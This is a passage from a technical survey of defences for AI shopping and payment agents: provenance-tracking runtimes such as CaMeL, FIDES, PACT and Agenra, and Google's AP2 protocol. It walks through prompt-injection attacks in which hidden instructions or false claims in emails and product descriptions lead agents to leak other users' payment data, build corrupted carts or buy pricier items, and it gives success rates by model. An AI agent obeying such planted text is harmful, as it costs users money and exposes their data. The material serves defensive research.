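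The researchers also built a gambling system out of four services: a betting site, a cashier, a coin tosser and a token issuer. No protocol existed for this combination, so they worked only from the predicate. It required, among other things, that the payment match the bet and the coin toss match the gambler's guess. The record of one bet contained seven functions, and Corral verified the resulting program of more than 300 lines in about half a minute.

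Chen and colleagues reviewed 14 flaws that earlier papers had reported in online payment and sign-in systems, and concluded that CST would prevent 12. They tested four of these by attacking their own systems, in one case after putting the flaw back in, and confirmed that the attacked transactions failed verification. For the other eight, they reasoned from how the attack works. One of the eight was the Interspire attack, in which a shopper moved the signed number of an expensive order into a session where he had paid for a cheap one. Under CST, the signed number would come with its own record, which would contain no payment step.

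The remaining two flaws were outside the scope of CST. In one, the code that Amazon gave shops for checking its signatures accepted an attacker's certificate. CST assumes that every party checks signatures correctly. In the other, a communication mode in Adobe Flash ignored the browser's rules for keeping websites apart, which exposed a user's secret data to a malicious page. CST doesn't cover flaws in the platform a service runs on.

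The 14 cases leave out the 2011 attacks on Buy.com and JR.com, two stores that ran their own closed software. The JR.com attack might well have passed this predicate, which compares the payment with the order. JR.com didn't create an order until the shopper had paid, so an order created at the attacker's price would match the payment.

In another experiment, on which party should check what, the researchers built three sign-in systems that broke the rules of OAuth 2.0 but still satisfied the predicate. OAuth requires the identity provider to check the address to which it sends the user back. In one of the three systems, the provider instead passed the address to the website, which checked it. That system was just as secure, because one of the parties still checked the address.

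CST still relies on some work by developers that the verifier can't check. Corral could compare strings but couldn't analyze code that joined or split them, so the researchers had to separate the core logic from the code that reads and writes messages. They also wrote short substitutes, called stubs, for database queries and the decoding of signed data. If a stub behaves differently from the real code, Corral could prove something false about the real system. Someone also has to write the predicate in advance. That is reasonable for a checkout, which millions of people use in the same way, but an agent's user may ask for a combination of services that no developer anticipated.

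### Honesty about the code

CST assumes that the companies other than the attacker tell the truth about the code they ran. A hash identifies a piece of source code, but it doesn't show that a server executed it. If Amazon sent the hash of the usual `pay` function while running a version that credited somebody else, TStore's certifier would find the old proof in its cache and approve the purchase. A company could also send a false record by accident if it updated its code but forgot to update the hash, which it computes once per version.

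This isn't a large extra risk for a shop, since the shop already relies on Amazon to report truthfully whether a customer has paid. But CST always treats the shopper's browser as untrusted, and it would treat an AI agent that carried messages between a shop and a cashier the same way. The agent could deliver records they had signed, but the certifier would treat any unsigned value from the agent as arbitrary.

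## Runtimes that track where each argument came from, 2023 to 2026

The shoppers in the checkout attacks changed values on purpose. An AI agent can send a wrong value even when its user is honest, because its model may follow instructions planted in a web page. Unlike a cheating shopper, the honest owner of an agent wants its calls checked, and can change the software around the model to check them.

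From 2023 onwards, researchers built this check into the runtime, the software that runs the agent. The runtime records where each value came from and blocks calls that break a rule. This doesn't require a model that can resist prompt injection or any changes to the services.

### Two models, only one of which can act

Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the "dual-LLM pattern" in 2023, which uses two large language models (LLMs). *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes it as a separation of duties. A privileged model plans the task and makes the tool calls without reading untrusted data directly. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that data and returns values. The runtime stores these values in variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing their contents.

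Suppose an email has a hidden line telling the agent to send money to a thief. Only the quarantined model reads the line, and it can't send money. The attacker can't add a call to the plan, but can still corrupt a value that the plan uses. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection makes the quarantined model quote some notes in a reply, and the plan then sends the reply. The notes leak even though the privileged model planned every step.

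### CaMeL

In 2025 Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues added rules about values to the pattern, in a system called CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. If a user asks the agent to pay Bob the amount in his latest email, a simplified program might be:

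```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
amount = quarantined_model("What amount does this ask for?", email)
transfer(recipient="Bob", amount=amount)
```

The transfer then goes through four steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, before either model has seen the email. This fixes the recipient as Bob.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and stores it with a tag (a "capability") that records where it came from and who may have it.
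3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount. The interpreter stores the amount with a tag showing that it derives from the email.
4. Before calling `transfer`, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that examines the tags on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

If Bob's email quotes a message in which an attacker has written "the total is $800", the quarantined model may return 800. The planted text can't redirect the payment or add a second one, but the $800 payment will go through if the policy accepts amounts from emails. Because the tag records where the number came from and not whether it is right, a stricter policy that blocks this payment also blocks every honest request of the same kind.

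CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). AgentDojo is a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, some of which contain planted instructions. Garby and colleagues later reported that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of banking tasks it completes. Tallam and Miller also point out that CaMeL trusts the user's own message, so an attacker who gets the user to paste in a crafted prompt reaches the privileged model directly.

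Garby and colleagues also found a gap in the tagging. Suppose a program sets a variable called `rich` to true, then changes it to false only if the bank balance is low. CaMeL updates a variable's tag only on the branch that runs, so when the balance is high and the program skips the change, CaMeL doesn't mark `rich` as depending on the secret balance. The program can then send an email if `rich` is true, which reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values according to the branches that led to them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* says this mode is designed to close such a channel, but doesn't model it.

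Garby and colleagues' system tracks these dependencies, and they proved its guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The system completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL does with CaMeL's checks turned off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

Policies on values are also harder to write for some agents than for others. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model split to agents that operate a computer. In place of such policies, it restricts how the agent can call the quarantined model and builds redundant checks into that model's work.

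### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole program in advance, so it can't easily handle a request such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", where the next step depends on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time.

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people allowed to read the data. Data combined from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people allowed to read all the sources may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both.

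The same rule applies to what a model writes. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its input influenced its output, so the output gets the combined label of everything the model has read. A single untrusted email would therefore make all the agent's later calls untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding such text from the planning model. If a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, the agent works as follows:

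1. The planning model asks for the emails. The runtime labels them untrusted, stores them in its own memory and shows the model only a name, `#read_emails_0`.
2. The planning model asks a quarantined model to summarize `#read_emails_0`. The runtime stores the summary as `#query_llm_0` and labels it untrusted too.
3. The planning model calls `send_message` with the recipient from the user's request and `#query_llm_0` as the message.
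4. The runtime replaces the name with the actual summary and checks the policy. The policy can require that both the decision to send and the recipient come from trusted text, while allowing an untrusted message. The planning model has read only trusted text, so the call goes ahead.

An instruction hidden in one of the emails can't change the recipient, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that it could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

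The planning model can also request a hidden value, but its later calls then count as untrusted. A less restrictive option is to send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy may accept the answer because an attacker can influence only one bit.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o, pairing each user task with every attack in the same environment. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either, not counting cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policy allowed. But the researchers had labelled a field untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. The checks therefore work if the labels are right, but a developer who has to label data without knowing where the attacks are may do worse.

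The checks also stopped some legitimate work. The percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack were:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks, and 16 points more when both used o1, a reasoning model. Many of its failures in banking were intentional, because those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

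Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons with an unprotected agent are unfair. Real products usually ask a person to approve every consequential action, so the comparison sets a protected agent working alone against an unprotected one with unlimited human help. Prudentia, their follow-up to FIDES, tells the planning model the policies and lets it ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate calls. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. The researchers counted the approvals that would have been needed and assumed the user would grant them.

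Microsoft has since added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers have to label their own data sources, and the framework treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted by default.

### PACT and the role of each argument

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, object that CaMeL and FIDES make one decision about a whole call. If a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to their boss, the page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A rule for the whole call either blocks this request or lets the page choose the recipient.

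The criticism is overstated. FIDES can already require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message, and a CaMeL policy can refuse an email because of where the recipient's address came from. What Fan and colleagues add is a general scheme for writing such rules, called PACT ("Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts"). It works in four steps:

1. A contract for each tool gives every argument one of six roles: target (such as a recipient or web address), command, credential, content, selector (which object to act on) or control (a setting that changes the tool's behaviour).
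2. Every value has a tag that lists its sources and a trust level. The levels, from highest to lowest, are trusted constants, the user, tool output and external content.
3. When values are combined, the new tag lists all their sources and takes the lowest trust level among them.
4. Before a call, the runtime compares each argument's tag with what its role requires. Content may come from a web page, for example, but a target may not.

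Fan and colleagues first tested the rule on 17 scenarios in which they supplied the correct source of every value. PACT made no mistakes. Their imitation of FIDES blocked three legitimate actions and missed five attacks, and their imitation of CaMeL stopped every attack but blocked six legitimate actions. The real FIDES can set different rules for different arguments, so these results are evidence against whole-call rules more than against FIDES.

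In normal use, PACT has to infer the roles and sources itself. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources correctly. It infers a value's source by matching text, applying rules of thumb and, in unclear cases, using a language model. This brings back some of the dependence on a model's judgement that the runtime was meant to remove. CaMeL and FIDES need less guesswork because their runtimes move the stored values themselves.

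Fan and colleagues then ran AgentDojo with five models. With the three they call strongest, PACT and CaMeL both blocked every attack. PACT completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 28.9% to 30.9% for CaMeL. The blocked attacks are little evidence of either system's security, however, because these models resisted 88.9% to 96.3% of the attacks without any defence, so only one to three of the 27 succeeded.

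The runtime must keep a record of sources over several steps. When Fan and colleagues removed that record in a separate test, the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%, because untrusted text could pass through an intermediate tool and come out looking like ordinary tool output.

Counting successful attacks also misses calls that a defence would have allowed but no attacker tried. In *Ajar* (2026), Sharma and colleagues test defences with calls that go beyond what the task needs and calculate the fraction each defence allows, weighted by harm. Of the five defences they tested on AgentDojo, two differed by less than 0.009 on this measure but by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks they completed, so a defence that blocks more useful work isn't necessarily stricter about excess calls.

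### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Even if every argument has an acceptable source, the call itself may be unwanted. Suppose a coding agent reads the log of a failed test. The log can properly identify the file that failed, but it shouldn't be able to make the agent change the file twice. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, requires three separate kinds of authority before a call can go ahead:

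- **Field authority** covers each sensitive argument. Its value must come from a trusted source, or trusted code must have validated it for that particular field. A file path found in a log can fill the `file_path` field after such a check, but it can't choose the tool or mark a change as approved.
- **Effect authority** covers text that a tool will execute or apply, such as a database command or a patch to a program. For a patch, it specifies the exact change to a particular starting version of the code.
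- **Invocation authority** covers the call as an event, including when it happens and how often the agent may retry it. It is a permission that the runtime uses up before making the call.

All three must refer to the same "manifest", a record that identifies the exact action by its hashes. If anyone alters the action after approval, the hashes no longer match and the runtime rejects the call. The online shops of 2011 lacked such a link between a payment and its order.

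The system also tracks what influenced a choice, which can differ from where the text came from. A tool's name may come from a trusted list, but if a line in the log led the model to pick that tool, the system treats the choice as coming from the log.

In tests with four open-weight models, 45 of 240 proposed actions had an unauthorized field and 16 included an unauthorized call, but the runtime didn't execute any of these. In 400 coding episodes, it again executed no unauthorized actions, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. Of the other 169 episodes, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 had no authorized effect, and 35 ran as authorized but didn't accomplish the task. The protected runs on AgentDojo also had no unauthorized actions, but only 199 of 720 episodes across all test conditions ended in a safely completed task.

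Santos-Grueiro also compared the full system with simplified alternatives on 20 attacks. The full system blocked all 20, and a version that checked only each argument's source according to its role blocked 12. That version approximates the idea behind PACT but isn't PACT itself.

### Agenra and identical text from the wrong producer

An agent might also supply the right value without obtaining it in the right way. In the Citi and Chase example, it might guess $300 and be correct. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language that can distinguish, inside a runtime, between correct values that were obtained in the right way and those that were not.

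Their main example is an agent that has to send Alice the public parts of a private report, once. A tool called `Sanitize` removes the private parts, and the policy requires the message body to come from `Sanitize`. The runtime stores each tool's result under its own identifier, and the agent passes these identifiers instead of the text. When the agent calls `Send`, the runtime looks up which tool call produced the body. If the body came from another tool, the runtime blocks the message, even if the text is identical to `Sanitize`'s output.

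Agenra checks the recipient differently. The policy names one directory lookup as the authority for Alice's address, and the runtime compares the proposed address with the result of that lookup. If the two match, it doesn't matter where the agent got its copy, because the source of an address doesn't affect whether it is correct. For the report, however, the application relies on the process that produced the text.

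The origin rule checks only the last tool, so an agent could still run `Sanitize` on an attacker's text and send the result. A second rule, requiring that the input to `Sanitize` come from the private report, prevents this and still allows all six legitimate ways of ordering the steps. The runtime can't detect a missing rule or a compromised directory. If the directory were compromised, the runtime would send the report to whatever address the directory returned.

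Shivakumar and colleagues tested an earlier version of Agenra, without the origin rule, on live agents. Planted instructions led an agent using the model Qwen to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and one using Hermes in 1 of 20. Agenra prevented all of these, as did a simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand. Under attack, the Qwen agent completed the proper delivery in only 5 of 20 runs and the Hermes agent in 10 of 20, with or without a guard. The researchers later replayed the recorded calls and found five that the earlier policy had allowed even though the body came from the wrong tool. The origin rule rejected all five.

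Shivakumar and colleagues also implemented the report task on CaMeL's policy engine, which made the same decisions as Agenra in all 384 cases that varied the order and content of the steps. On CaMeL they had to write their own code to track the recipient and the number of sends, while Agenra's policy states both directly. The two systems can therefore enforce the same rules, but Agenra's rules are easier to inspect and revise.

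### What an outside service can rely on

All these guarantees depend on the runtime working as intended. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. Fan and colleagues include the tool contracts and the software that tracks sources in their trusted computing base. Santos-Grueiro assumes a trusted host and says that proving anything remotely about a compromised host would need a separate mechanism. The person who runs the agent may be able to ensure that these assumptions hold.

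A good runtime can record that the $300 came from dividing Citi's figure by four, but an outside bank such as Chase can't tell whether the runtime's checks were on, because it would receive the same request either way. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, the agent's owner can switch off the checks with one setting, `enable_policy_enforcement=False`, which is meant for trial runs.

The runtime could send its labels to Chase, but Chase would have no more reason to trust the label "trusted" than the $300 itself. Under Wang and colleagues' rule for unsigned values, Chase would treat the label as if the attacker had written it. A similar problem arises when one agent passes data to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) studies attacks in which instructions planted in a database spread from one agent to the next.

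A runtime can also sign a record of each tool call, as some designs from 2026 do, but Chase then has to decide whether to trust the signer. It might trust a well-known company that hosts agents for its customers. But users who run the software on their own computers hold the signing key and can sign whatever they like. Even if the runtime is honest, Chase would have to trust it about every value it carries, from any service, whereas Chase needs to trust Citi only about the balances of Citi's customers. The task-scoped authorization that Sharma and colleagues proposed in March 2026 avoids this by having Chase do the checking itself.

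Many agents never cross such a boundary, though. A company may run an agent that reads from the company's database and writes to its files, using tools its developers wrote. In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports submitted by the public. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. The file-reading tool labels its result private and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the runtime blocks the comment. The developers control the runtime and the tools, and the passwords are their own. They would gain little from having the tools sign messages to one another, because anyone who took over the runtime could call the tools directly. A signature wouldn't have stopped this attack either, because the passwords in the comment would have been genuine.

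The runtime still needs some basis for labelling values that come from outside. Costa and colleagues mention that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, which would justify labelling the address as trusted while the email's body stays untrusted. PACT treats whatever its tools fetch from outside as external unless a trusted attestation supports a different label. If a shop signed its cart total, a runtime could check the signature and allow that number as the payment amount, while refusing a number from a stranger's product review on the same page.

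## Payment protocols in which the merchant signs the price, September 2025 to 2026

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) requires merchants to sign the shopping carts of AI agents that buy from them. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and released the current version, v0.2, in April 2026. According to AP2's home page, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, will continue to standardize the protocol through its working groups.

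A mandate in AP2 is a signed record of what a user has authorized. In the 2025 version, an intent mandate recorded the user's goal in free text, a cart mandate signed by the merchant listed the goods, and a payment mandate authorized the payment. The 2026 version has only checkout mandates and payment mandates, and each can be "open" (sets limits in advance) or "closed" (covers one specific purchase).

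### Who answers for what

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles:

| Role | What it does | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Creates and signs the checkout | The items and the price |
| Trusted surface | Shows the terms to the user and obtains a signature | The user's consent |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment, such as a card | That the agent may use this card for this purchase |
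| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment for the merchant | That the payment belongs to this checkout |
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart and carries the messages | Nothing that the others accept without a check |

The trusted surface is a screen, for example in a banking app, that shows the user exactly what they are about to sign. It must not use a language model. The merchant, the credential provider and the payment processor may use one to communicate, but all validation has to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. A merchant's chatbot can therefore negotiate with a shopping agent, but persuading the chatbot cannot get an invalid signature accepted.

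AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* gives the reason for this rule. It assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker.

The company that makes a shopping agent might also run the trusted surface and sign the mandates with its own key instead of the user's. The *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which adds AP2 to a shopping protocol called the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), explains that the merchant then takes the company's signature to mean that the user consented. The merchant therefore has to trust the company, though not the model it runs. Alternatively, the user can sign with a credential issued by a bank or card network.

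### A purchase with the user present

Suppose an agent has found a pair of shoes for $80. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the rest of the purchase:

1. The merchant creates a checkout, which lists the items, their prices and the total, and signs it.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which cards the user has, and selects one.
3. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate contains the signed checkout and a hash of it, called `checkout_hash`. The payment mandate contains the amount, the payee, the card and the same hash, under the name `transaction_id`.
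4. The trusted surface shows the drafts to the user, confirms the user's identity (with a fingerprint, say) and signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the hash with that of the latest checkout it signed, then asks its payment processor to take the payment.
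7. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate contains the same hash. It signs a receipt for the payment, and the merchant signs one for the order.

The agent carries most of these messages but gains nothing by altering them. If it changes $80 to $8, the merchant's signature no longer verifies and the hash no longer matches. If it combines a payment mandate for a cheap item with an expensive cart, as in the Interspire attack, the two hashes differ. The payment mandate also names the payee, which shops using Amazon Simple Pay failed to check.

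Under UCP, the merchant signs every checkout response, and the shopping platform must verify that signature before showing the checkout to the user. When the mandate comes back, the merchant confirms that the signature inside it is its own and that the items and totals still match the current session. A bank or court may need to check the same signature months later, after several systems have stored the checkout and perhaps reordered its fields. UCP therefore requires the merchant to put the data into a standard form before signing it, so that anyone can reconstruct the exact bytes that were signed.

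The credential provider sees the hash but not the cart, because it doesn't need to know what the user is buying. A hash of the cart alone wouldn't keep the purchase secret, since the provider could hash every likely cart and look for a match. AP2 prevents such guessing by hashing the merchant's signature together with the cart and requiring a kind of signature that includes random data.

### A purchase without the user

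AP2's worked example is a limited-edition sneaker that costs $199. Suppose a user is willing to pay up to $200 for it and wants the agent to buy it while they are away:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, which lists the acceptable items, quantities and merchants, and an open payment mandate, which sets limits such as a maximum amount and a list of payees. Both include the agent's public key.
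2. The trusted surface shows the limits to the user and signs the open mandates. The user leaves.
3. The agent later fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout for $199.
4. The agent drafts closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own private key. Each contains the hash of the checkout and a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
5. The agent sends both payment mandates to the credential provider and both checkout mandates to the merchant. Each recipient verifies the signatures and hashes, and checks that the purchase is within the user's limits.

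The payment then goes ahead as before. The agent's signature counts only because the user signed an open mandate that contains the agent's key. In the worked example, that mandate expires after an hour.

Checking a cart against the limits can take some computation. A user might ask for one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with both the red and the blue shoes has the right number of items but isn't what the user ordered. The merchant has to match each item in the cart to one entry on the user's list, with nothing left over on either side. AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of the most that can pass through a network, in which the entries and the items are the nodes.

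Like the caveats in a macaroon, the limits are fixed values and can't refer to an amount the agent hasn't looked up yet.

A second weakness is that a hijacked agent could use a single open mandate to approve several purchases. AP2 forbids an agent to sign another closed mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. But this rule depends on the agent's compliance, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Credential providers and payment processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

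### January 2026: the first red-team study

Researchers have found three kinds of weakness in AP2:

- An implementation bug is a mistake in the code, which another program could avoid while following the same specification.
- A missing binding is a failure to tie together two facts that ought to match, such as who the user is and whose cards the agent looks up.
- A corrupted choice occurs before anyone signs. The agent picks the wrong product, and every record of the purchase is accurate.

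In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system to the 2025 specification, with four agents that all used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash model. In every trial, the user asked for basketball shoes to wear outdoors.

In their first attack, a merchant hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first. The agent did so in all ten trials, and in six the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request, for example by ignoring a preferred brand. Without the instruction, the agent never put an irrelevant product first. This is a corrupted choice, although the researchers measured only the ranking and not what the user bought.

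In the other attack, a dishonest user tried to talk the agent into revealing someone else's account data. This worked in two of ten trials, and the agent made a partial attempt in three more. In one of the successful trials, the system accepted the user's claim to be another person without verifying it. The system lacked a binding between the logged-in user and the account the agent opens. No mandate could have prevented the leak, because the agent looks up cards before there is anything to sign.

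Ten trials of one task on one model show that both attacks are possible, but not how often they would work on other tasks or models.

### July 2026: fourteen flaws in the sample code

Google publishes sample programs to show developers how to implement AP2. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) audited the Python samples for v0.2.0 and found 14 flaws, none of which depends on a language model's behaviour. Louck identified the flaws by reading the code and confirmed one against a running server.

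Three of the flaws occur only in the Python code, and Google's version in the Go language avoids them:

- A certificate check passes if the list of trusted authorities is empty.
- The merchant's tools answer callers who haven't identified themselves. This is the flaw that Louck confirmed on a running server.
- The credential provider verifies the mandate but not the identity of whoever presents it.

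Eight more flaws are in both versions or in code they share. In one, the program checks that a payment token is unused, then marks it as used in a separate step, so two requests that arrive together can both spend it. Louck measured a race of this type and found no double spending with one worker process. With two, it occurred in 30% of trials when the gap between the steps was 0.1 milliseconds, in 57% when it was 2 milliseconds, and in every trial when the requests were synchronized. The group also includes a failure to check for revoked tokens and debugging logs that expose mandates.

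Louck attributes the remaining three flaws to the specification, which doesn't tie the email address in a request to the user making it, ensure that nonces are fresh, or enforce limits on who may receive the money. A developer could therefore follow the specification faithfully and still have these flaws. Louck argues that the eight shared flaws will also persist whichever implementation people use, but a developer who wrote new code could avoid them.

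Louck's proposed defence, PCAT, is a program that inspects web traffic between agents and services. It stopped the token race and the calls from unidentified or unauthorized callers, and it blocked none of 10,000 legitimate requests. The flaws were in sample code, and the audit didn't find that anyone had lost money through them.

### August 2026: limits that the merchant helped to write

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to AP2 v0.2 and scores each for five ways of deploying it. Eight threats scored "High" in at least one deployment. When eight other experts scored a sample of the threats, their answers led to the same severity level in 111 of 120 cases. This suggests that people can apply the scoring rules consistently, but it isn't evidence of how likely the attacks are. The researchers found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their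 own and demonstrated five attacks that together involve all eight High threats.

One of these begins with a user who asks an agent to buy a camera for at most $50 while they are away. Part of the agent is a model that compares draft mandates with the user's request, but a careless update has made it too willing to accept excuses. The attack goes as follows:

1. The merchant's terms state that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
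2. The merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee.
3. The agent copies this into the open payment mandate, which now has a maximum of $80 and no restriction on who gets paid. The checking model accepts the merchant's explanation.
4. The trusted surface describes the purchase as a $50 camera with some headroom, and the user approves it.
5. The merchant signs a checkout for the same camera at $80, and the agent buys it.

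Every signature is valid, and $80 is within the limit the user signed. A merchant is the authority on its own prices, but in this case it also supplied the user's spending limit. Aviv and colleagues recommend that merchants' text never be able to raise a limit or remove a restriction. They also want the trusted surface to display the exact maximum, state when the payee is unrestricted, and reject a maximum above the one the user asked for.

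In another demonstration, a thief with a stolen card number runs their own shopping agent. AP2 lets a payment mandate carry `risk_data`, information that helps the payment companies decide whether to demand extra proof of identity. In Google's sample implementation, the agent fills in this field and nobody checks where the contents came from. The thief's agent writes that the risk is low and that the cardholder has already passed the extra check, so the payment companies skip it. The fix is to accept such data only when the trusted surface or another authorized source has attested it.

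The other three demonstrations exploit missing bindings around AP2 more than in the mandates themselves:

- An attacker advertises a web address one character different from the genuine one, and an agent that doesn't compare them exactly falls back to the 2025 version, which has weaker protection against replays.
- A competitor on a shared tool server gives its tool almost the same name as the official price tool. It learns the details of live purchases and uses them to call functions reserved for the credential provider.
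- A credential provider that serves many shops stores all their payment tokens together without recording which shop each belongs to, and one shop obtains a token for a rival's customer.

All five attacks depend on a particular fault in the deployment, such as a loose comparison or a badly worded prompt. They show developers which faults to avoid, but they are not evidence that every AP2 system is vulnerable.

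### September 2026: a false premise in a product description

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran Google's v0.2.0 sample system without modifying it and added a malicious merchant. The user, the agent's software and the credential provider were all honest. The merchant controlled only its own listings, and tried three kinds of attack through the text of its product descriptions:

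| Attack | What the text made the agent do | Gemini model | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Look up another user's payment methods | 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 |
| Branded Whisper | Build a cart that didn't match the listing | 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
| Selection Whisper | Choose a more expensive product | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 |

AP2's sample agents use the Flash-Lite line by default. The researchers had refined the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds, during which the success rate rose from 32% to 90% for Vault Whisper and from 14% to 56% for Branded Whisper. The figures therefore apply to a persistent attacker. The three rates also come from different scenarios and two models, so they don't show which attack is most dangerous.

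Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper give the agent orders, and developers can train a model to ignore orders that it finds in a web page. In Selection Whisper, the merchant makes a false statement of fact instead of giving orders. For example, the merchant may say that the cheaper product has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one, which leads the agent to recommend the expensive one.

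All 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested were vulnerable to this, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and more capable models weren't reliably safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the false claim in 41.1% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 typically declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, asked the merchant whether the cheaper product was available, or suggested a third option. A model can evidently learn to treat a seller's claim as something to verify, but a shop or bank can't tell which model a customer's agent is using.

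The weakness also appears outside AP2. In two unrelated agent systems, a false claim led the agent to choose the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials and 29 of 30 trials, and the agent never chose that product without the claim. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim all eight times the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials in which it read the same sentence on a web page.

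### An authentic price and a sound choice

Suppose a shop sells two suitable pairs of shoes, one for $60 and one for $80, and falsely tells the agent that the $60 pair is no longer available. The agent puts the $80 pair in the cart, and the shop signs a checkout for $80, the real price of that pair. The purchase is within the user's $100 limit, and all the hashes match. AP2 has established that the price is authentic, but the user has still paid $20 more than necessary.

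Having the shop also sign its product descriptions wouldn't prevent this, though it would help the user prove later what the shop had claimed. No service has the authority to attest that $80 was the right choice, because the user left that judgement to the agent.

According to AP2, prompt injection can lead an agent to buy the wrong thing, but the merchant's signature protects the offer and the user's limits cap the damage. This holds when the limits are well chosen, since a user who allowed $100 can't lose more than $100. But the sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no limits. It relies on the user to check the final cart, which correctly shows the $80 pair but doesn't have to show the $60 pair.

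### Binding the cart to the listing

Louck and colleagues propose A-VIP, a defence that mostly ignores what merchants write and checks whether the records agree with one another. It has a separate remedy for each attack.

In the defense against Vault Whisper, the agent no longer tells the credential provider whose cards to look up. It sends the current login session's number, and the provider works out who the user is. The provider returns a single-use token that only one merchant can redeem, for one cart and a limited time. The researchers specified these rules formally, and a program that searched every possible state of a small system with three users and two sessions found no way to break them. They concede that an ordinary access check at the credential provider would also stop the leak, but it wouldn't stop someone from reusing a token for a different cart.

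Against Branded Whisper, the agent's software saves a copy of each listing when it displays the products. A-VIP then rejects a cart if:

- it contains an item that wasn't in the listing, or one at a different price;
- the quantity is greater than the user asked for;
- the total isn't the sum of the lines;
- the payment would go to someone other than the merchant that displayed the product.

Together with checks for replayed mandates, these rules rejected all seven types of corrupted cart in the tests, and they don't depend on how the merchant words its text. By contrast, when the researchers let two language models rewrite the attacks to get past a text filter, 79% of the Branded Whisper texts succeeded.

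The shopping agent saves the listing, so the saved copy is only as trustworthy as the agent. Louck and colleagues assume that the agent is honest and that only its model can be misled. A shop or bank that treats the whole agent as untrusted, as AP2 advises, can't rely on that copy.

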